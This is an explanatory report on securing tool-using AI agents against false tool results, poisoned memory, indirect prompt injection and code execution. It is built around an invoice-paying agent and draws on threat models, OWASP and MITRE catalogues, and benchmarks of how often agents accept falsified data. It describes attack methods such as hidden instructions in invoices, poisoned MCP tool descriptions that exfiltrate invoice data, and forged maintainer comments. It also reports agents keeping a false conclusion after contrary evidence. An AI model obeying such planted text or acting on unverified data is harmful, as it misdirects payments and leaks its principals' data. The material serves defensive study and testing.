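# False tool results and poisoned memory compared with code execution in AI agents

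## What an agent relies on and how it can be compromised

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools and reading what they return. The tools may search the web, query a database, send email, run commands or pay a bill. Ordinary software called the harness carries out the tool calls and passes the results back to the model. The agent acts for a person or an organisation, its principal, and uses access that the principal has granted.

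The security of an agent system depends both on who can run programs on its machines and on whether the information the agent reads, or has kept from earlier work, is reliable enough to act on. An attacker can do harm through either the machines or the information. For example, false information can lead an agent to pay the wrong person even when its machines are well defended.

The running example is a company whose agent reads 1,000 supplier invoices a month. The agent looks up each supplier's bank details in a register, remembers suppliers from one month to the next, and may pay up to 5,000 euros without a person's approval.

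### One turn of an agent's work

A model acts on the outside world only through other software. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *How tool use works*, the model outputs a structured request that names a tool and its arguments, and other software runs the operation. That software usually belongs to the developer, but for a few tools, such as web search, it runs on Anthropic's servers.

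OpenAI's coding agent Codex follows the same cycle, as *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes. The harness assembles a prompt from the standing instructions, the tool descriptions and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model either requests a tool call or returns a final message to the user, which ends the cycle. If it requests a call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. Everything from the user's request to the final message is one turn, which can include hundreds of tool calls.

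In one turn, the invoice agent's model might request the newest invoice, which the harness fetches from the mailbox. The model then requests the bank details of the supplier named in the invoice, and the harness looks them up in the register. Finally, the model requests a payment, and the harness sends the request to the bank. The model receives only the text that the harness places in its context (the material it uses to produce its next output), and has no direct contact with the supplier, the register or the bank. Anything the agent reads in this way while working is an observation, and an observation that an attacker has invented or altered is a falsified observation.

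Each new query to the model includes the earlier tool calls and their results, so a false result from the third call is still present at the thirtieth. When a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items that represents what has happened so far. A false statement can presumably survive this step even if the tool result that introduced it is removed.

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's context into instructions, which come from the developer and the user, and data, which the agent gathers as it works. Some data fields come from the tool's own logic, such as the sender of an email, while others contain whatever an outsider chose to write, such as the subject and the body. Only punctuation and tags separate these two kinds of field. A conventional parser treats those marks as fixed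 boundaries, but a language model reads them as more text and infers the structure, sometimes wrongly. The model also has no built-in record of where a passage came from or what authority it carries. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the trouble with agents to this gap.

Some of this material stays in the agent's memory after the turn ends. This memory consists of notes, preferences, summaries or past cases that the agent stores and reads again in later sessions. In Anthropic's *Memory tool*, it is a set of files that the model checks before starting a task. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) gives an example similar to the invoice agent. On Monday a user asks an agent to retrieve an invoice and keep its details, and on Tuesday the user asks it to pay that invoice. A false account number in the invoice does no harm until Tuesday, when the agent may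 be working from its notes alone.

### Integrity, authenticity and truth

Security engineers call the property at stake integrity. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) collects more than twenty definitions of the term in its glossary entry *integrity*. A typical one requires that nobody has altered the data without authorisation since it was created, transmitted or stored. Authenticity is a separate property, which NIST's *authenticity* defines as data having come from its claimed source.

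Neither property makes a statement true. W3C's *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (2024), a draft web standard for credentials that software can check, warns that a credential can pass verification and still make false claims. An email to the invoice agent can come from the supplier's real mailbox, arrive unaltered, and give the wrong account number because a thief has taken over the mailbox. The register can return an entry exactly as stored after someone with a valid login has changed it. A digital signature would verify in both cases. The agent needs something closer to an unusual definition of integrity in the NIST glossary, written for positioning, navigation and timing services. There, integrity measures how far a user can trust the information to be correct and includes timely warnings when the user should not rely on it.

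Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, extend the idea from data to the agent's whole conduct. They want an agent's execution to reflect what the user intended, much as a correct compiler preserves the meaning of a program, and they break this into four requirements:

- Tool integrity: every software component does only what it declares.
- Instruction integrity: every action traces back to an instruction from an authenticated user.
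- Data flow integrity: the values in a tool call respect rules about where data came from and where it may go.
- Judgment integrity: hostile but irrelevant content does not sway the agent's decisions.

They write judgment integrity as J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d), where q is the user's query, d is the data the agent must read, J is the resulting decision, and δ is any insertion that would not change the right answer. Their example is a paper that contains praise of itself. The praise adds nothing to the paper's technical contribution, so an agent reviewing the paper should reach the same verdict with or without it.

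Qu and colleagues argue that the four requirements together are sufficient, because at each step an agent reasons, constructs an action or executes one, and the requirements cover all three. The argument is weakest for false facts that are relevant to the task, such as a wrong bank account number for a payment. On the natural reading of the formula, the wrong number changes the answer that a careful reader of the same document would reach, so judgment integrity does not rule it out. A data flow rule could catch it, but only if somebody has specified which source account numbers must come from and that source is right.

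### False facts, hidden instructions and attacker code

*Oracle Poisoning* (Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) shows how a false fact can mislead an agent without any instruction attached. In one experiment, an agent answered questions about software by querying a knowledge graph, a set of items and the links between them, that described a very large body of code. The researchers asked whether a certain path through the code cleaned user input before it reached the database. The agent found no record of the path and said it could not confirm this. The researchers then added three entries to the graph, including one for a cleaning function that did not exist in the code. The agent followed the links and concluded that the risk of an attack through that input appeared to be mitigated.

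The researchers had not modified the agent, the tool definitions or the server. The agent's inference was reasonable given the data it received. It then responded less reasonably when the project's work records showed no trace of the function, explaining that such records do not track every code change and keeping its conclusion.

False data can also corrupt a payment. In an example from *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a user asks an agent to send a colleague half the cost of a team dinner, but a spurious correction in the transaction data changes the total. The agent picks the right tool and recipient but sends the wrong amount. Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) observe in *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* that developers test agents for performance and not for scepticism. Ordinary evaluation is therefore poorly suited to finding this weakness.

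In indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in content that the agent will read, and the agent follows them. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) first described this attack in *Not what you've signed up for*. Earlier work on prompt injection had assumed that the attacker was the user, typing directly into the model. Greshake and colleagues showed that an outsider could inject instructions remotely by planting text where an application was likely to retrieve it. They demonstrated this on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and test applications built on GPT-4. The planted text could sit on a web page, invisible to human readers, or arrive by email, and a short injection could direct the model to fetch a longer one. They also pointed out that an injection copied into an application's memory would persist across sessions.

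Choi and colleagues offer a compact way to state how a hidden instruction differs from false data. Write the model's output as LLM(I, T, U), where I stands for the instructions, T for trusted data and U for untrusted data. The attacker adds some text A to U. An instruction injection has worked if the model behaves roughly as though A were part of I:

LLM(I, T, U + A) ≈ LLM(I + A, T, U)

A data injection has worked if the model behaves as though A were part of T:

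LLM(I, T, U + A) ≈ LLM(I, T + A, U)

In the first equation, the agent abandons the user's task for the attacker's. In the second, it continues the user's task but uses the attacker's values. One example from Choi and colleagues is an email whose body imitates the start of another email, so that the model perceives a second message from a trusted sender. They class both attacks as indirect prompt injection, but reserving that term for instructions distinguishes them more clearly. A falsified entry in a supplier register is simpler than either attack because the false value is in T from the start, so the model doesn't have to misread anything.

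Planted text can steer a model, but the model can then do only what its tools allow, so Greshake and colleagues' comparison of retrieved prompts to "arbitrary code" can mislead. In a code execution compromise, the attacker runs programs of their choice on a machine that hosts the agent or its tools, and restrictions on the model's tool calls may no longer matter. Qu and colleagues describe an add-on for generating images whose hidden code reads the user's SSH key, a credential for logging in to other computers, and sends it away without needing to deceive the model. Isolation protects only the tools it covers. The sandbox in Codex, which limits what a running program can reach, covers the shell tool that Codex itself provides, but Bolin notes that tools from outside servers have to enforce their own guardrails.

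An attacker can use one kind of attack to carry out another. *MalTool* (2026), a study of malicious tools, includes among its harmful behaviours code that inserts crafted records into an agent's memory, so an attacker who controls a machine can also control what the agent believes. In the other direction, Choi and colleagues forged the apparent author of a comment on GitHub, the code-hosting site, so that it seemed to come from a project maintainer. This was enough to make coding agents with legitimate access to a command shell run the malicious commands in the comment.

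### Why false facts and hidden instructions need no break-in

In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, a study of payment tools and other tools with real-world effects, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) writes that "the adversary controls content, not code." Such an adversary can succeed because the agent already has the access the attack requires. For example, a stranger who cannot log in to a company's bank can still send the company an invoice, which its agent may be able to pay. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) lists some resources that the agent can reach but the attacker typically cannot: the victim's local files, stored credentials and internal services.

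The pattern is much older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code, had permission to write in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system allowed it, and the billing information was lost.

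The user had not broken into anything. Hardy argues that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the user who invoked it and its own licence to write in the directory, and had no way to specify which to use for a given file. The code was correct until Tymshare added the licence. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. The user would have had to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user with no right to write to the billing file would not have had a capability for it.

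Much like the compiler, an agent with a payment tool acts with its principal's authority on details that other people supply. Mellafe Zuvic applies Hardy's point to the frameworks developers use to build agents. Giving an agent a tool for changing a payout account is a separate decision from approving a change to a particular account. A format check can reject a malformed account number but cannot confirm that a well-formed one belongs to the right business. In the public code of LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, Mellafe Zuvic found no default check that authorises the specific values in each call before the call runs.

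It is less clear whether the agent's version of the problem can be fixed. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C contrasts prompt injection with SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Developers can stop SQL injection with queries that keep data and commands apart. A language model just predicts the next token, or fragment of text, and has no such separation internally. David C therefore calls it an "inherently confusable deputy" and concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable, which leaves designers to limit the damage. The argument is persuasive for hidden instructions. False facts would remain a problem even if it were wrong, because a model that perfectly separated data from instructions would still read a wrong account number as ordinary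 data.

The invoice agent is vulnerable to all of these attacks. An attacker could plant a false fact by changing a supplier's account number in the register, and the agent would pay genuine invoices into the attacker's account until somebody noticed. An attacker could also hide an instruction in an invoice, in text that the model would read but a clerk would not see, telling the agent to pay a supplier the company has never used. Code execution could come through, for example, a flaw in the software that opens invoice attachments. An attacker could use the flaw to run a program on the harness's machine, steal the bank credentials and, if only the harness enforces the 5,000-euro limit, ignore that limit.

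## Drawing up a threat model for an agent with authorised tools

A threat model is a written statement of what an attacker can change, what harm could follow, and which parts of the system lie beyond the attacker's reach. For an agent whose tools are all authorised, an analyst can draw one up in four steps:

1. List every channel through which text reaches the model.
2. Name everyone who can write to each channel.
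3. Write down what the agent may do after reading it.
4. State which components have to be honest for the channel to be reliable.

Starting the threat model from channels, rather than from a list of known attacks, helps to include false facts. Such lists tend to begin with hidden instructions and may omit a wrong entry in a database.

### Listing the channels and their writers

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, give a starting list of inputs that covers all information entering the agent's context: the user's prompt, tool results, memory records, and text the agent itself has generated. Girrens and Wang add tool metadata, meaning the names, descriptions and parameter formats that the model reads to choose a tool. Malicious metadata can bias that choice before the agent calls any tool.

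Microsoft describes an attack through metadata on an agent much like the invoice agent. A finance team's agent has a list of approved vendors, a mail connector, and an outside service that checks bank details. The service connects through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to tools. In an update to the service, a developer changes the long tool description that the model reads but leaves the tool's name and visible summary alone. The new description includes an instruction to gather the last thirty unpaid invoices and attach a summary of them to the next call. When an analyst later asks a routine question about a supplier, the agent sends the invoice summary along with its query, and the service returns a plausible "validated". An inventory that listed only the service's answers would have missed the tool description, which was the channel the attacker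 used.

A single tool result can need several rows, because an outsider writes the body of an email but not its sender field. A channel's writers also include the writers of whatever feeds it. If a clerk copies bank details from an email into the supplier register, anyone who can email the clerk has some influence over the register. Siu and colleagues trace each value to all its sources and take the union. For agent memory, that union may include the writers of every other row.

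*From Assistant to Double Agent* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) offers a useful test of harm for the third step. Its benchmark for OpenClaw, a personal assistant that runs on the user's own machine, counts an attack as successful if the agent discloses private data, makes a tool call that the scenario forbids, or does harm after the attacker has stopped supplying input. Text from any channel can influence any later call in the same turn, so the table for the invoice agent gives only the most direct danger in each row.

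| Channel | Who can write to it | What the agent may do after reading it | What has to be honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions and user requests | The developers and the finance staff | Start any task that its tools allow | Staff accounts and the harness |
| Tool names and descriptions | Whoever maintains each tool | Choose a tool and decide what data to send it | The maintainers |
| Sender and message ID of an email | The mail service | Match an invoice to a supplier | The mail service, and whoever controls the supplier's mailbox |
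| Subject, body and attachments | Anyone who can email the company | Set the payee and the amount, then request payment | Nothing: the analyst treats this text as hostile |
| Supplier register | Staff with edit rights, the register's operator, and anyone using a stolen login | Pay genuine invoices into the listed account | Everyone with edit rights, and the operator |
| The bank's reply to a payment request | The bank, and the software that relays the reply | Record an invoice as paid, or pay it again | The bank, the connection and the harness |
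| Agent memory | The agent, after reading any other channel, and anyone with access to the stored files | Reuse a supplier's details next month | Every source of the stored notes, and the storage |

The bank's reply is easy to overlook because it arrives after the decision to pay. A false report that a payment has failed contains no instruction, but it could make the agent pay twice.

### Attackers by access

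An attacker who writes outside content can send an invoice, post a comment or edit a web page. Choi and colleagues assume that this attacker knows the format in which the agent receives data but has no control over the agent, its prompts, its tools or the services that host the content. The attacker cannot change an email's sender field but can write a fake one in the body. Escaping, which marks punctuation as plain text for a parser, does not reliably prevent this. Against state-of-the-art agent defences, injected instructions succeeded in at most 0.7% of attempts, while imitated data succeeded in up to 50%.

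The attacker can also be a user of a shared agent, whose orders the agent is supposed to follow. This attacker cannot change the tools or the formal access rights but may benefit from the agent's own rights. In an example from Siu and colleagues, an employee with no access to the personnel database asks an agent that has access to show all salaries. Similarly, a clerk who may view invoices but not approve them could ask the invoice agent to pay one. If the agent keeps one memory for all users, information can also pass between them, as when a cooking assistant mentions one user's grocery budget to another.

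The operator of a tool controls the tool's description, what it returns, and what happens to the data the agent sends it. Someone who intercepts the traffic between tool and harness has similar control over the results. Neither can rewrite the user's request or the results of benign tools, although one false result can affect how the agent uses everything else. Choi and colleagues exclude this attacker by assuming benign tools. Wang and colleagues include an attacker who controls a service endpoint that returns data to the agent.

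An attacker who can run code on the host can alter the context before it reaches the model, edit memory files, change the reply that the user sees, and use stored credentials without involving the model. A malicious tool package that runs outside a sandbox can give its author this access. Checks that run on other machines, such as a payment limit that the bank enforces, still apply. Wang and colleagues exclude attacks that compromise the host's operating system or change the agent's code, so their results cover only the other attackers.

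### Falsified results and injected instructions in a formal model

Siu and colleagues, whose framework dates from March 2026, define precisely how a false result from a corrupted tool differs from an injected instruction. In simplified notation, the language model f produces an action a from the user's prompt p, the memory M, and the trajectory Tr, which is the record of earlier actions and observations:

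a ~ f(· | p, Tr, M)

The action is secure if four properties hold, where o is the objective in the user's prompt:

- Task alignment: o is a permitted objective and the trajectory serves it, written H_Tr(Tr, o) = 1.
- Action alignment: the action itself serves the objective, written H_a(a, Tr, o) = 1.
- Source authorisation: the instructions behind the action came from authenticated sources, or H_a = 1.
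- Data isolation: a graph of permissions, R, allows every flow of information from its source to its destination.

H_Tr and H_a are oracles, idealised judges that real software can only approximate.

An indirect prompt injection occurs when an unauthenticated source causes an action that does not serve the agent's task (H_a = 0). If a recipe written by an outsider tells a cooking agent to bake at 350°F, the instruction is harmless because baking serves the task. An email that tells a summarising agent to send out customer data is an attack.

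An agent's action can be entirely proper even when the tool it calls is corrupted. Suppose a shopping agent places an order with the right arguments, so H_a = 1, but the tampered tool sends the goods to the attacker's address and returns a false confirmation. The attacker has controlled the tool's execution without giving the agent any instruction. Siu and colleagues class this as a failure of task alignment because the false confirmation enters the trajectory and makes H_Tr return 0.

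That step does not follow from their definitions, because H_Tr depends only on the trajectory and the objective. If the false confirmation matches an honest one word for word, the two trajectories are identical, so H_Tr has the same value for both. The value can change only after further evidence arrives, such as a complaint that the goods never came. A monitor that reads the agent's record therefore needs outside information to catch a well-made false result.

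Siu and colleagues' source condition has a gap that matters for payments. In one example, a recipe site contains the words "use payment method ending in 9876". They call using that method a violation, even though the purchase serves the user's objective, because only the user should choose how to pay. But their combined formula requires H_a = 1, which automatically satisfies the source condition. The condition therefore never excludes anything, and the formula allows the recipe site's choice of payment method. An invoice that states its own account number raises the same issue, so the company still needs a rule about where account numbers may come from.

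Siu and colleagues derived the four properties by sorting the attacks in 87 papers, and they expect that later work may find attacks that need further properties.

### Harm inside and outside the agent's permissions

A fixed rule can block an action outside the agent's permissions. If the invoice agent requests a payment of 6,000 euros, software can compare the amount with the 5,000-euro limit and stop the payment, even if false information has misled the agent. The same rule would not stop a payment of 4,000 euros to a supplier whose account number a thief has changed, because the tool, the supplier and the amount are all permitted. A limit on single payments also doesn't cap the total. With 1,000 invoices a month at up to 5,000 euros each, the agent could pay out 5 million euros a month without anyone's approval.

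Microsoft's example is similar. The company had approved the tool, the database query ran with the analyst's own permissions, and the data went to a server already on the list of allowed destinations. Harm can also come from combining permitted steps. Siu and colleagues describe an agent that copies a sensitive file into a shared code repository and later opens the whole repository to every user, with each step serving the agent's task.

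Checking R only requires looking up a list of permitted pairs, but checking H_a requires judging the purpose of a call. A cooking assistant may be allowed to read medical records but have no reason to query them when the user wants recipe ideas. Software can approximate this judgement, for instance by asking a second language model whether a call fits the task. Siu and colleagues cite results from AgentDojo, a benchmark of agents under injection attack, in which the two defences closest to such a judgement cut attack success by 86% and 88%. Defences that only marked outside text or repeated the user's prompt cut it by at most 28%. One of the two stronger defences also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 69.0% to 41.5%.

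Those figures concern injected instructions, which often produce actions that look out of place. Paying a genuine invoice into a false account fits the task, so checking whether an action fits the task probably offers much less protection. The analyst can sometimes cover such an act with a fixed rule that narrows the permission, such as requiring a person to approve the first payment to any new account number.

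### An assumption that removes a channel

*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) presents a defence that learns what an agent normally does and blocks actions that depart from it. The system records where each value in a tool call came from and applies up to three checks. First, a classifier compares the pattern of calls and sources with earlier legitimate runs. If the result is unclear, the system checks against a list of known values from trusted sources. If the case is still unresolved, a language model compares the action with the user's request. On two benchmarks, AgentDojo and AgentDyn, the system blocked 94.3% of successful injections and let through about 95% of legitimate runs.

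These results hold under a threat model in which Sequeira and Iqbal trust the harness, the tool implementations and the user. They also trust the language model, except that hostile content may mislead it while it runs. They assume that all retrieved content reaches the agent without tampering, which leaves attacks on the network connection out of scope. They trust tools that read data the company controls, such as an email client's contact list, so an attack can arrive only through tools that read outsiders' content.

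The 94.3% figure has no bearing on an attack in which a thief uses a stolen login to change an account number in the supplier register. The register belongs to the company, so its answers count as trusted. The classifier has learned that a register lookup followed by a payment is normal, so the payment may well pass the first check. If it reaches the last check, the judge finds that the user asked to pay a supplier and that the agent is paying that supplier.

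The assumption is a fair way to isolate one problem for study, but a company that adopts the defence has to add the missing row back to its own table and protect it by other means. Sequeira and Iqbal also exclude attacks that affect only what the agent writes, such as a wrong summary of an email, and ambiguous requests, such as "pay the bill" when there are several invoices, both of which the invoice agent's principal could face.

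### Checking the table against OWASP and MITRE ATLAS

Published catalogues of attacks can help an analyst find rows missing from the threat model. In December 2025, OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, released a list of ten risks for agents, numbered ASI01 to ASI10 (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*). MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, maintains a larger catalogue of attack techniques, *ATLAS* (2026). The October 2025 additions in MITRE's *Updates* (2025) include poisoning an agent's context through its memory or the current message thread. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* dates the technique "Escape to Host" to February 2026.

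The invoice agent's main risks correspond to the two catalogues roughly as follows.

| Attack on the invoice agent | OWASP category | ATLAS technique |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction in an invoice | ASI01, Agent Goal Hijack | AI Agent Context Poisoning: Thread |
| Changed account number in the register | ASI06, Memory and Context Poisoning | AI Agent Context Poisoning, in its general form |
| False supplier details in agent memory | ASI06, Memory and Context Poisoning | AI Agent Context Poisoning: Memory |
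| Tool description or result altered by the operator | ASI04, Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities, often with ASI02, Tool Misuse | AI Agent Tool Poisoning |
| Attacker's program on the host | ASI05, Unexpected Code Execution | Escape to Host, if the program starts in a sandbox |

The changed register entry is the hardest to classify. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* defines ASI06 to include planting false knowledge in the stores an agent retrieves information from, which covers the register. The general definition in MITRE's *AI Agent Context Poisoning* is broad enough to cover it too, but both subtypes involve an attacker who prompts the model, which a thief who edits a register does not do. False results from a corrupted tool are easier to classify, because MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Poisoning* explicitly includes redirected outputs.

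The remaining OWASP categories can serve as a checklist. ASI03, Identity and Privilege Abuse, is a reason to check what a clerk can obtain through the agent. The table needs another row for ASI07, Insecure Inter-Agent Communication, if the invoice agent ever receives messages from other agents. ASI08, Cascading Failures, and ASI09, Human-Agent Trust Exploitation, apply after the agent reports a payment, when accounting software or a manager may rely on a false statement. ASI10, Rogue Agents, covers agents that misbehave of their own accord, so it has no row in a table of outside influences.

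MITRE also grades techniques by whether they have worked in research, worked in a realistic exercise, or been used by a real attacker. An analyst with limited time can use the grades to decide which rows to protect first.

### What developers tell their models to trust

Model developers publish rules on how much weight a model should give to each channel. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), which sets out how its Claude models should behave, recognises three kinds of principal: Anthropic, the operators who build products on Claude, and the users. Tool results, documents and search results are "conversational inputs", which have no authority over Claude. If an email contains instructions, Claude should take that fact into account without obeying them. It should treat the output of a subagent, another instance of Claude handling part of the task, in the same way.

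Anthropic's rules cover what Claude should believe as well as which instructions it should follow. Claude may reasonably trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, and it should be sceptical of low-quality websites. This advice is sensible, but it doesn't protect the invoice agent from a false entry in the supplier register, because the register is an established source and a well-formed false entry gives no evidence of a fault.

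When text in a user's message purports to come from the operator or from Anthropic, Claude should generally give it only the trust due to a user unless its source is verified. Claude can be less wary of instructions to be more cautious, since a forged request to hold a payment usually does less damage than a forged request to make one.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) directs its models to follow a chain of command. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explains that instructions can come from OpenAI, developers and users, and that each has an authority level used to resolve conflicts. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 edition, gives the order as platform, developer, user and guideline, with untrusted data ignored by default. "Ignored" presumably means that the model should not follow instructions in such data, because an agent has to read an invoice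 to pay it.

Ranking instructions does not determine whether the agent should believe an account number. OpenAI also says that its production models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec. In the last column of the table, the analyst should therefore not assume the model will ignore hostile text or doubt a false result.

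## Testing an agent with false tool results

To test whether an agent will doubt a false tool result, a tester gives it a task with a known answer, alters what one of its tools returns, and records what the agent does. Researchers ran many such tests in 2026. Agents accepted plausible false results at rates that varied with the tool and the task, but often enough that a company should not rely on the model alone to catch them.

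### How a paired test works

The tester runs the same task twice with the same model, tools and data. In one run the tools work normally. In the other, a proxy program between the tool and the agent changes part of a result before the agent reads it. For the invoice agent, the proxy could let the register lookup run and then replace the supplier's account number in the result.

In *When Tools Silently Lie*, Tao and Yin (2026) write the true result of calling tool f with input x as o = f(x). The agent instead receives õ = P(f, x, o; θ), where P is the proxy and θ specifies the change. The data behind the tool stays the same, so there is still a well-defined right answer, and the agent may find it by looking again. If the tester edited the data itself, the agent could read it correctly and still give a wrong answer.

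The final answer alone doesn't show what went wrong. An agent may never call the altered tool, or it may check the false result and still use it. Testers therefore record several measures:

| Measure | What counts | Share of which runs |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | The final answer is correct | All runs |
| Drift | The agent commits to a wrong verdict | Runs with a definite verdict |
| Adoption | The final answer uses the false value | Runs in which the false result reached the agent |
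| Blind adoption | The agent adopts the false value without checking it or noting a problem | Runs in which the false result reached the agent |
| Adoption after checking | The agent gathers fresh, relevant evidence and still adopts the false value | Runs in which the false result reached the agent |

Zhan and colleagues define the drift rate as the probability that r ≠ y given r ≠ ⊥, where r is the agent's verdict, y is the truth and ⊥ means the agent declined to answer. The rate includes mistakes the agent would have made anyway, so a reader has to compare it with the error rate on clean data.

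Suppose a tester runs the invoice agent 100 times with an altered account number. The agent receives the number in 80 runs and pays into the false account in 30 of them, including 10 after rechecking the register. Adoption is 30/80, or 37.5%, and adoption after checking is 10/80, or 12.5%. If all the other runs end correctly, task success is 70%, but that figure includes the 20 runs in which the agent never received the altered number.

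A third condition, in which the tool returns no evidence, shows whether a false result is worse than none. In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) added this condition to a test on questions that require facts from several Wikipedia pages. They scored answers from 0 to 100 by word overlap with the correct answer. GPT-4o scored 65.8 with honest search results, 52.7 with none and 2.8 with misleading ones. The smaller Qwen2.5-7B scored 44.8, 22.3 and 4.7. Qwen2.5-7B recovered to 39.1 when only an early result was misleading and later searches returned honest text, so false results did more damage when they persisted.

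### False content and false trails in POTEMKIN

In April 2026, Zhan and colleagues released POTEMKIN, a test harness with a proxy that can intercept the results of any tool connected through MCP. It answers from saved copies of web and citation data, so changes on the live internet do not affect the comparison. The researchers ran five agents more than 11,000 times, allowing at most ten tool calls per task. Some runs tested false content, and others false trails of references.

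In the content test, an agent searched for evidence and judged whether a claim was true. The researchers placed false text in one, three or five of the ten passages that the search returned. Average drift was 40.2% with one false passage, 55.8% with three and 57.9% with five, compared with an error rate of 7.9% on clean data. One false passage was therefore enough to produce most of the drift seen with five.

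Drift also varied with the style of the false text. Passages in the neutral tone of a news agency produced 54.8% drift, compared with 42.4% for formal academic prose and 36.9% for hedged rumour. A filter that looks for sensational or pompous writing would miss the neutral passages, which were the most effective.

Zhan and colleagues also report that agents rejected true claims 14.5% of the time when the wording was cautious ("results suggest") and 6.8% of the time when it was confident. The percentages for individual agents imply only about ten errors with cautious wording and five with confident wording, so this finding needs a larger test.

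In the test of false trails, agents reviewed the literature by following references through a collection of 9,878 real papers. The proxy added invented papers whose reference lists led to other invented papers and eventually back to the start. In one task, Qwen2.5-72B had to find the most influential papers on Adam, a common method for training neural networks. It opened an invented survey with 450 invented citations, spent 75% of its steps among invented papers, and listed the survey as a key source with high confidence. A comparable trap for the invoice agent would be a supplier record that refers to a successor company whose record refers back to the original supplier.

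Agents opened at least one fake paper in 59.1% of runs, and in those runs they spent about 55% of their steps on fake papers. The agent kept revisiting fake papers in only 0.9% of runs, although the researchers describe the failure as a collapse into infinite loops. In 27.0% of runs it followed the fake references without looping, and in 30.6% it completed one loop before exhausting its budget. The usual harm was wasted effort and a fake source in the final report.

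Resistance to false content did not reliably predict resistance to false trails. A statistical model trained to predict failures on one test scored 0.55 and 0.58 (0.5 is chance) when applied to the other. This is a good reason to run both tests, but it does not support the stronger claim in the paper's abstract that resistance to one attack often increases vulnerability to the other. Among the four agents that used their tools regularly, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest failure rate and Qwen2.5-72B the highest on both tests.

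Zhan and colleagues later repeated part of the work on GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5, with 100 scenarios per model for each attack. With false text in half the passages, mean drift was 42.5%, down from 58.4% for the original five agents. Mean trap entry was 72.7%, which they call essentially unchanged, but that is true only if the original average leaves out Llama-3-70B, which hardly used its tools. Rates for individual models also changed substantially, falling from 94.6% to 51.1% for the GPT model and rising from 25.3% to 58.0% for the Claude model. Once inside the trap, the newer agents spent a smaller share of their steps on fake papers, 35.9%.

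### Why an agent that rarely uses its tools can look robust

Llama-3-70B entered a trap in only 5.6% of runs, the lowest rate among the original five agents. But it both opened a paper and followed a reference in only 8 of its 450 runs, and it entered a trap in 7 of those 8. It called no tools in 43% of runs and only ran a search in another 49%. An invoice agent that never consulted the supplier register would avoid false register entries in the same way, but it would not be able to do its job.

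Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate also rose, from 25.3% to 50.9%, when Zhan and colleagues counted only the runs in which it used the tools properly. They recommend reporting this conditional rate with the share of runs it covers, and treating an agent that barely uses its tools as untested. But the conditional rate can be too high, because opening a fake paper and following its references counts as proper use. A run in which the agent ignored the fake paper and stopped would be excluded, so the true vulnerability probably lies between the two figures.

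### False results in data analysis: ToxicBench

Tao and Yin published ToxicBench in September 2026 to test agents that answer questions about tables. In one task the agent has to find the store with the highest revenue. The correct answer is Store B, with $450,000, but the proxy swaps the labels, so the agent reads that Store A earned that amount. Checking that the amount falls within a plausible range would not catch the error, because the amount is right. The agent would have to check the original rows to see which store earned it.

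The main evaluation has 118 tasks. In 58, the proxy alters numerical results, for example by multiplying a total, reversing a sign or changing a ranking. In the other 60, it alters what the data means, for example by swapping the labels of treatment and control groups or supplying an outdated description of a column. Tao and Yin ran a GPT model in three common agent frameworks.

| Framework | Success with true results | Success with altered results | Fall in points | False result reached the agent | Blind adoption |
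|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 99% | 67% | 32 | 86% | 38% |
| smolagents | 98% | 59% | 39 | 74% | 53% |
| AutoGen | 92% | 66% | 26 | 86% | 27% |

The drop of 26 to 39 points in task success understates the effect of receiving a false result, because it is measured across all runs, including those the attack did not reach. If the attack did no harm in those runs, task success fell by roughly 30 to 53 points in the others.

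Results differed for other models. On a subset of 34 numerical tasks, averaged over the three frameworks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 99% to 78%, GPT-5.4-mini from 99% to 49%, and Qwen3.6-35B from 86% to 53%.

Tao and Yin then tested whether a second attempt would help, using Claude Haiku 4.5 on the full 118 tasks. With altered results, a single attempt succeeded 89% of the time. Running the task again from the beginning and keeping the second answer raised this to 100%. When the second run was given the first answer to verify, the success rate was only 90%, and a version with a general checklist reached 97%.

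The plain retry worked largely because the proxy altered only the first suitable result, so the agent could read true data on the second attempt whether or not anyone had asked it to check. The weak result for the verification request may be partly a scoring error. People who graded a separate sample of 20 tasks gave that method 100%, where the automatic scorer had given it 80%. Runs with a retry also took longer, averaging 35.9 seconds instead of 16.9.

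### When the check returns false data too

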